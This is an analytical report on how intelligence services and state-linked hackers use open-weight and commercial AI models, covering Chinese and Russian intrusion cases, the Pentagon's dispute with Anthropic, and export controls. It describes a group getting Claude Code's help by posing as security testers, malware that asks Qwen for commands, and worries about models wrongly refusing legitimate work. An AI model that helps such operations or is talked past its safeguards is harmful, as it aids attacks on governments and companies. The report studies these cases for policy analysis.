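A Chinese defence contractor says it has supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources. Based on this claim, Haver considers it "likely" that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence. The claim fits the purchase notices, but contractors want future customers to think the military already trusts their products. It is also unclear from the claim whether the model runs on the PLA's machines or the contractor's.

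The House committees have evidence of more direct contact between an intelligence unit and a model developer. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. In an annex to their report, the committees say with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, though IANS notes that they do not say what the visitors discussed.

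Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, developed GLM-5.3. The bureau could download that model without visiting anyone. If the visits concerned GLM at all, the visitors presumably wanted something a download does not provide, such as help from engineers, an unreleased version or a version trained on the bureau's own material.

Such help would be an advantage that Russian or Iranian services do not have. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report on China says the PLA uses a policy called military-civil fusion to get continuing support from the country's commercial AI developers. But the visits are weak evidence of any particular deal, because a company's headquarters gets many kinds of visitors. The committees may know more than they published, since their report also has a classified annex.

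### Chinese hacking groups that use DeepSeek

The best evidence that state-affiliated hackers use open-weight models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in August 2026, reports that such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware.

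In recent months TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, which show that the hackers used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write code that exploits software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's e-mail system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek, though TeamT5 says it cannot always identify the model.

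The doubling in attacks is harder to interpret than the logs, because the story does not give the number of attacks or the period, and a security firm can count only the attacks it learns about. The groups may also have hired more people or received more assignments in the same period, and the number of successful attacks may not have doubled. Still, one would expect a skilled team to carry out more attacks when it no longer has to do its own scanning and scripting.

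The published account does not say whether the groups ran DeepSeek themselves or used the company's service. TeamT5 may know, because a script that uses a model normally contains the address of the machine running the model. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, says the hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. That would be true of both the hosted and downloadable versions. The Zhuhai hacker described earlier used DeepSeek's own servers, and hackers who have nothing to fear from a Chinese provider have little reason to maintain their own.

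TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3 and believes the model is too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot had published the weights only about a month earlier, so there had been little time to catch anyone using them. A server with eight B300s costs about $600,000, which might deter a small contractor but is very little for a ministry.

Such contractors can be small. The same story reports that the security firm CyCraft studied a Chinese company of about ten people that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). Its customers included at least four hacking groups, and one group's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. The company would need the revenue from eight to 13 sales to buy one Kimi K3 server.

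This company used ChatGPT to help build software to decrypt an employee's Signal messaging database, which the hackers had copied during an attack on a Western think tank. Another group, Slime22, used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network, posing as an engineer testing its security. Chinese hackers could use DeepSeek freely but still turned to American models for some jobs, much like the state users whom Anthropic and Google caught.

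The security company Deepwatch summarises a report by the research firm Hunt.io on suspected Chinese state operators who attacked targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan and Anthropic's commercial tool Claude Code to carry out commands. Their infrastructure included 13 rented virtual servers in Hong Kong. V4-Pro needs about eight H200 GPUs, which ordinary virtual servers do not have, so the model probably ran on a commercial host's machines. If so, the operators still relied on a commercial provider for their planning, though not on Anthropic.

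The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by DeepSeek. The breaches are evidence of what the model can do. But not every attack with a DeepSeek model is a state operation, so they are evidence about intelligence services only if someone links the attacker to one.

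### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

The July 2026 attack on Taiwan is one of the best-documented intrusions by AI agents, but it leaves almost every question about open-weight models unanswered. The agents took the personnel records mentioned earlier, mapped 21 government systems and broke into 85 user accounts, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The attack also reached the nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

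Dream, the firm that discovered the attack, found the hackers' entire workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the system used two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and gave each agent its own target or technique. The agents used backup and test systems to get further into the network.

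Hermes and OpenClaw are open-source programs that can work with either a hosted or a local model, so their use does not show that the model had open weights. Dream could not identify the model even though it had the workspace.

Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. The head of the Taiwan Network Information Center called it the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry said hackers combined conventional methods with AI agents. The ministry's description is probably safer because it allows for the role of the people who chose the targets and built the system.

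Nobody has established who the hackers were. Their documents contained simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not, and outside experts suspect a Chinese group. But Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports only that the ministry blamed overseas hackers, and neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed a Chinese origin. Even if the hackers were Chinese, they could have been officers, contractors or criminals hoping to sell the records.

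### Russian malware that asked Qwen for instructions

More is known about the model and who hosted it in a Russian case. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that e-mails to Ukrainian government bodies had carried malware called Lamehug. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Google reported the same malware that November under the name Promptsteal.

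The Lamehug malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands to run on a victim's computer. Most malware already contains its commands, but Lamehug contained written descriptions of tasks, such as listing the computer's hardware and network connections. It sent these to the model and ran the commands the model returned. It also searched the user's folders for office documents and PDFs, and sent what it found to the attackers.

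Lamehug used a model with open weights, but it accessed a copy hosted through Hugging Face, so the hackers still depended on a provider. Hugging Face could have blocked their access keys, and anyone watching the victim's network could have seen the requests leave.

Concealment is a more likely reason for using Hugging Face than lack of hardware. The malware had to contact the model from the victim's computer, and a private server would have given the Ukrainians an address to block and investigate, while a connection to Hugging Face could pass for a programmer's normal work. Hardware is an unlikely obstacle because, at four bits per weight, this model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good gaming card.

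The model played a small part in Lamehug, because an experienced programmer could have written the same commands in advance, and some security researchers regarded the malware as an experiment. The case does show that hackers linked to an intelligence service had chosen an open-weight model for a real attack by mid-2025, but that is far less than a service running its headquarters on such models. More than a year later, another Russian group was relying on Claude Code for much harder work.

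Much of the published evidence about Iranian and North Korean users comes from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see only what happens on their own services. For example, APT42's use of Gemini to invent a persona does not show whether Iranian services also run Qwen in Tehran. The case that both countries run models locally therefore rests mostly on how feasible a small deployment would be for them.

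### Why local use is hard to see

The table compares the main cases, including Lakana 360, the surveillance system that a consultant built in Mali with Claude's help.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research model, 2024 | Llama 13B | Probably on the researchers' machines | Military and university researchers |
| Contractor's tool for public sources | Based on DeepSeek | Unknown | The PLA, according to the contractor |
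| Chinese military request, May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | On an isolated network, if anyone delivered it | A military body |
| Attacks that TeamT5 studied | DeepSeek and others | Unknown | Groups affiliated with the Chinese state |
| Attacks that Hunt.io studied | DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Claude Code | Probably on a commercial host's machines | Suspected Chinese state operators |
| Intrusion in Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, suspected Chinese |
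| Lamehug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Through Hugging Face | Probably Russian military intelligence |
| Lakana 360 | Local models, almost certainly open-weight | On the service's own premises | Probably Mali's state intelligence service |

Lakana 360 is the only case that involves a working system, local models and a probable intelligence service. The Chinese documents show that the PLA wants such a system, has buyers working on it and can get the hardware. At least some Chinese military intelligence units therefore very likely run open-weight models on their own networks. Russian services likely also run models locally, given the chips already in Russia and APT28's experience with Qwen, though the public evidence is thinner. How much useful intelligence any of these systems produces is unknown.

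The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence against this conclusion. An analyst in Moscow who translates a stolen e-mail on an isolated network leaves nothing for an outsider to find. If ten services had such systems and each had a 10 per cent chance of exposure in a given year, there would be a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that the public heard about none of them that year.

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from mistakes or from the use of somebody else's systems. The Zhuhai hacker's agent exposed a home folder, and CyCraft found the hacking company's screenshots on a public shared drive. Anthropic learned about Lakana 360 only because the consultant designed it with Claude, and it learned about a PLA-linked researcher's local model in the same way. If the consultant and the researcher had used GLM for the programming, their local systems might still be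 secret. Insiders sometimes reveal a system, as they did with the language model that Israel's military intelligence trained itself, but a service cannot rely on its rivals' staff for such disclosures.

The public record is skewed towards certain countries and kinds of work. China appears often, partly because its military advertises many of its purchases, while most intelligence services publish nothing comparable. Hacking appears more often than translation because an intrusion has a victim who may notice it.

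Even a discovered intrusion may reveal very little about the AI model used. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes SilkParasite, a group that spied on governments in Central Asia. The security firm Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group is connected to China. SilkParasite maintained seven families of malware for controlling victims' computers, five of them previously unknown.

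Bitdefender suspects that SilkParasite used AI to write its malware, because the code contained leftover test functions and dummy encryption keys. Two of the programs also had the same overall design, although one was written in the programming language Go and the other in C++. The group may have given an AI model one specification and asked for a version in each language. These clues don't show whether the model was Claude, DeepSeek or a retrained copy of Qwen that the group ran itself, and a more careful programmer would have removed most of them.

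## When American and allied services lose access to a model

American and allied intelligence services can sign contracts for the best closed models, so they have less reason than Russian or Iranian services to hide how they use them. But they can still lose access. Since September 2025, both the Pentagon and an Israeli intelligence unit have lost AI services they relied on.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's ban

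In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI site, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

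Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

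Civilian agencies complied within days. The Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, and missed the deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a hurried migration to other companies' models, some tuned for military use. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the withdrawal came more than a month late and that nobody explained the delay. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had added two competitors to GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

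The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace one model, even with several rich companies eager to supply another. It still had AI to use in the meantime. Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, but objects to using an anti-sabotage law against a company for its public statements and negotiating positions. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, finding that all three were unlawful retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's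 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Former officials from both parties support the request and warn that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

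For now, the two rulings affect American intelligence agencies differently. The CIA can presumably buy Claude because it is outside the Pentagon, but the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon and comes under the surviving designation. Yet Judge Lin cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, the month after Hegseth's order. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, found that other agencies were just as keen to use it. A ban on a vendor is evidently hard to maintain when that vendor has the best model for the job.

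### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), it was a constrained version of Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, as Mozilla's technology chief points out (Krikorian, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Anthropic could not quickly separate American users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

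The government's reasons are still unclear. The newsletter Interconnects AI writes that Amazon, Anthropic's largest partner, had alerted the White House, and that there was real concern about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Mythos's ability to find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Both explanations could be true, because a jailbreak of Fable might have given the public something close to Mythos.

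Access to Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, when the department lifted the controls. The department had still not explained them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that access to Mythos would follow soon after.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. It is not public whether any of these users were intelligence services, or what they used instead. The order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so customers could use an older Claude model or switch to OpenAI. Changing models would have been a small nuisance for translation work, but a service preparing for a summit six weeks away would have lost the better model for nearly half of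 its remaining time.

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude because it used installed copies. Fable's customers did not have that time because Fable ran on a commercial service. An allied government with Fable on its own isolated network could have kept using it, though this might have broken the licence rules.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the unit's files, and found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

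On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. By then the unit had apparently saved its archive. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's operations.

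The seven weeks between the report and the cut-off gave the unit time to leave. A cloud company that acted without warning could do much more harm, especially if the customer had no backup.

Unit 8200 had also been building its own language model. The same three outlets reported in March 2025 that the unit had trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted calls and messages. Commercial models could handle formal written Arabic but were poor at the spoken dialects of Palestinians and Lebanese. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it was watching. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether analysts ever used the finished model.

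A specialised model like this may not need much hardware. Engineers estimate the work of training as:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The size of the unit's model is not public. If it has 13 billion weights, like the Llama model that Chinese military researchers adapted, and each Arabic word makes two tokens, training would take about 1.6 × 10²² calculations. If each H200 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 40 of them could finish in about 11 days. Collecting, transcribing and cleaning the intercepts would probably take far longer, and few organisations other than intelligence services have such material.

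A small model trained on phone calls would not replace Claude for programming or breaking into networks. The unit had its own model but still relied on Microsoft to store the recordings. A service that wants to be independent has to consider its storage, transcription and search software as well as its language model.

### What a vendor can do to an installed copy

American agencies have used closed models on isolated networks since 2024. In May of that year, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies. The model could read files but not learn from them, so one user's secrets would not turn up in another's answers. Scientific American reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. It reached a Palantir platform cleared to "secret" in late 2024. Microsoft's version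 still needed testing and approval when the company announced it, which may explain why it wasn't counted as the first.

Allies are buying similar systems. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency signed a contract for a version of Google's cloud that runs without a connection to the internet or to Google.

Anthropic does not see the prompts sent to an installed copy of Claude and cannot alter that copy, but it may still hear about an operation from the people involved. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

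In court, the Pentagon dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before approving it. They give each version prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people.

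The appeals court took the danger more seriously. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a design change that would stop Claude from doing work the contract allowed. The judges also worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly.

There was no evidence that Anthropic planned anything of the kind, but testing cannot rule out unwanted refusals. Suppose that a new version wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 10,000. The chance that testing with 1,000 such requests would reveal no refusals is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The headquarters of 2,000 analysts described earlier makes about 108,000 requests a day, so it would see about 11 refusals daily. An analyst can rephrase the question or ask a colleague, but the same fault in an automated weapon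 could be fatal. The judges' worry therefore applies much more strongly to weapons than to intelligence analysis.

The service can reduce this risk by keeping the old version until it has confirmed that the new one works. It can also install a second company's model, a step that would have made the Pentagon's migration easier.

### American open-weight models in government

An American open-weight model lets a service stop depending on its vendor without turning to a Chinese model. The American military was using such models before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Meta's licence forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The data company Scale AI then released Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 trained further on military doctrine and the laws of war. Scale offered it only inside controlled government systems.

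The gpt-oss models attracted more contractors. EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds offline models for soldiers, retrained the smaller one on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company says the retrained model matched or beat GPT-5 in nearly every setting on its own military tests. A contractor's own tests are likely to favor its product, but a small model trained on the right manuals could plausibly match a large one on questions about them.

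Lilt, a translation company that helps the American military analyse foreign intelligence, was less satisfied. Its software has to run on government servers with no internet connection, so Lilt could not use OpenAI's closed models. Wired reported in November 2025 that Lilt found gpt-oss weak in some languages, which fits the low multilingual score that CAISI gave the models. Language ability matters more to an eavesdropping agency than a good score in mathematics. The models also accept only text, whereas much intelligence comes as audio and images.

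Newer American models offer more choice. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with much of the training data and methods, so an agency can check more of what went into them. Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 and planned for the largest version to have about 500 billion weights. At four bits each, the weights would take up about 250 gigabytes, so half an H200 server could hold them with plenty of room for the text being processed.

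Amazon's Ergo is stronger, but Amazon published it only on 1 December 2026, too recently for any government deployment to have become public. Some of these models come from companies that sell the government chips or cloud services. An agency that runs Ergo on Amazon's machines would still be subject to Amazon's cloud terms, though not to its model policy.

### Chinese weights and the rules against them

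The best Chinese open-weight models are about three months ahead of the best American one, by Raschka's measure, but American and allied services mostly cannot use them. America's 2026 defence authorisation act ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government use in early 2025.

These bans began largely as a response to DeepSeek's app, which sends users' requests to servers in China. A copy of the model downloaded to an isolated network does not send data outside it. A better reason for banning the weights is that a model might contain hidden behaviour that its user cannot find. The case for a ban is weaker when the model translates public newspapers than when it writes code that runs on military networks.

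The bans may also be hard to apply to models that someone else has retrained. Thomson Reuters, for example, built its legal model on Alibaba's Qwen. An agency could buy a similar product from an American contractor without knowing where the weights came from, unless its contract required the seller to disclose their origin.

Britain and the Netherlands could still decide that a Chinese model on an isolated network is an acceptable backup, but they would risk trouble with Washington if they shared American intelligence on the same network. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the open-weight option as more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume, and an alliance like the Five Eyes increases that exposure.

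### Whether a usage policy is an obstacle or a safeguard

A government that holds a model's weights has no usage policy to negotiate. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* adds that such a government no longer depends on the vendor's finances or needs security clearances for the vendor's staff. OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss require little more than that users obey the law. The Pentagon could therefore download gpt-oss and use it with the same freedom it spent months demanding from Anthropic, though gpt-oss is weaker than Anthropic's model.

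Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a related argument about closed models for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot be sure what the system will do. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that the Pentagon call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because an officer facing an attack can't wait for a company's permission.

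Defenders of usage policies reply that allowing any "lawful" use permits too much. An American agency, for example, can buy location records from data brokers. Making sense of them once took many analysts, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person in a city before Congress had considered whether to allow it. Anthropic's limits covered this kind of surveillance of Americans but would have interfered with very little of the NSA's work abroad.

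But a usage policy is a weak safeguard. Anthropic cannot see whether the Pentagon follows the company's policy, and Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 only after journalists exposed the archive. The Pentagon could also find other suppliers quickly. Courts and legislatures have a better claim to set these limits, because voters have some control over them and none over Anthropic.

Negotiating a usage policy can still reveal a government's plans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that did not limit surveillance of Americans, and the public learned this because a company refused and the dispute reached newspapers and courts. If the Pentagon had installed gpt-oss for the same work, there would have been no negotiation and perhaps no dispute. This seems to be the best argument for usage policies, and it applies to any government that runs open weights, including those without independent courts.

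Krikorian similarly complains that no rules describe how governments may turn off a model like Fable. The Pentagon's critics want to restrict how it uses AI, while allied customers want limits on Washington's power to cut off their access.

### What states without a leading developer can do

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such states combine several kinds of protection:

- negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models
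- domestic control over the machines that run models
- open-weight models as a reserve
- capacity shared with neighbouring countries
- long-term investment in skilled people
- basic cyber security

A guarantee of access would need to come from Washington, because Anthropic could not keep a promise that the Commerce Department overruled. Even a guarantee of 30 days' notice would have kept allied governments from losing Fable in June 2026, since the controls lasted only 19 days. But a president who considers a model dangerous may ignore such a guarantee, so a service should not rely on it for anything urgent.

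Most allied services could run models in their own countries, because a headquarters needs only modest hardware. France has gone further by using a domestic supplier. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the Paris company Mistral for models that run on French infrastructure. Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, but no foreign government can switch them off.

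Sharing the cost of training a leading model looks much less promising. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, that cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. If training a leading model costs $1 billion in 2027, it would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in 2030. Ten countries that split the bill equally would each pay $0.8 billion to $4.3 billion. They would also have to agree on who could use the model for spying, which might include spying on one another.

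Allied services could share the smaller jobs more easily. The Baltic states, for instance, could jointly adapt an open-weight model to Russian military slang and each run a copy on its own network. They would have to agree on which intercepts to train it on, but none would need to share its intercepts after that.

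## What outsiders can still withhold or see once the weights are downloaded

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it doesn't improve by itself. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. If nobody published the weights of a better model for a year, a service still running Kimi would be about 14 months behind. Its engineers could retrain the model on their own files and write better software around it, but they would have to wait for somebody else to release a much stronger model.

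Few companies can train a capable AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models. The supply of new weights therefore depends mostly on companies in those countries and on what their governments let them publish.

### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

Most Chinese AI developers publish their weights and charge little for hosted access. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes the result as a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

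The Chinese state encourages this. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's cabinet has told the industry to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The leading developers are losing a lot of money, but state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them in business. The committee interprets this as a plan to make foreigners dependent and then charge them.

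Companies that release their weights for free have a reason to start charging. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Those investors presumably expect revenue, but free weights let any cloud company sell the same model.

Moonshot has already tightened its licence terms. In July 2025 the company asked only that very large commercial users of Kimi K2 display the model's name. A year later, the licence for Kimi K3 required big companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement (Willison, 2026). The requirement starts at $20 million in yearly revenue, a threshold that Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it.

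The new terms don't affect an intelligence service that runs its own copy of Kimi, because it isn't selling access, and Moonshot could hardly enforce them against a spy agency anyway. They matter more to a service that uses Kimi through a large cloud company, because that company might drop the model if it can't agree terms with Moonshot. The bigger risk is that Moonshot will eventually delay publishing weights, or stop publishing them, to protect its hosting income.

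### Beijing's draft export controls

The Chinese government may make that decision for the companies. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on both closed and open models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

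Later in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology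 for finding software flaws. The table shows how the draft would affect a foreign intelligence service.

| What the foreign service wants | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| Hosted access to a Chinese model | No control |
| New open weights that contain restricted technology | A licence, under a simplified procedure |
| A model trained on what Beijing calls "important data" | Restricted, whatever its size |
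| A model trained on "core data" | Banned |
| An agent built mainly for defence or core government work | Banned |

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the draft's thresholds for large models: more than 2 trillion weights, more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the first. It would probably not reach the second, because it uses 104 billion weights per token, and by the usual formula Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. The ranking matters most, because it will always cover the models a foreign service would most want.

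So far Beijing has let releases continue. Within a week of the proposal, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the proposal. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times commentary *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear that it can shut it off.

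China's own services could still get restricted models at home. A Russian or Iranian service would have to use them through a Chinese host, under the exemption for hosted access, unless Beijing gave it a private copy or it stole one. Chinese hosts could see how foreign users used the models, as American providers can now. Theft would be hard to rule out because a model's weights can be small enough to carry, and Kimi K3's fit on a single large disk.

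If all Chinese releases stopped, a service could switch to American models. Switching to Amazon's Ergo would set it back about three months, provided that Amazon kept releasing models at the same pace.

### What Washington could do about Chinese weights

AKE Group's risk briefing *China* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 also reopened a debate in Washington about whether to restrict open-weight models the way the US restricts chips. The House committee's recommendations include tracking where Chinese models run, penalising companies that copy American ones, and building an American alternative.

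Rules about what American companies may run would affect a service in Moscow only by reducing the Chinese developers' income. Sanctions on a developer could delay its next model, but they did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. The company was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. An American alternative with public weights would also help hostile services, because they could download it too.

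Washington could also put pressure on Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the downloads. The company's influence now extends to the software that runs the models. The founding team of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 changes to llama.cpp. Individual volunteers made about 65 per cent of the changes in the project's first months but only about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies took over more of the work.

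The study argues that control over local models has shifted to chipmakers, Hugging Face and the program's core maintainers. But an intelligence service depends only weakly on them, because the version of the program it has already downloaded keeps working and its engineers can add support for new models to their own copy. The program already has a section for Huawei's chips, with about 130 accepted changes.

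### Distillation and the next open model

American providers may also influence intelligence services that have never been their customers. If Chinese developers train their models on answers from Claude and GPT, blocking those answers could delay the next Kimi model or make it worse for everyone who downloads it.

In a September 2026 advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

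The companies reached the American models partly through "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen that hide a customer's location. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. State hacking groups use similar methods to keep access after bans.

China rejected the advisory the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce had earlier denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common practice in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). That argument makes the denial less convincing. American companies had made similar accusations before the agencies did. Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to Congress in April cites a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others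 of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Anthropic also found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded users' requests to Claude.

It therefore seems very likely that some copying took place. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese development is harder to accept, and some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, so they could at most have contributed to later versions.

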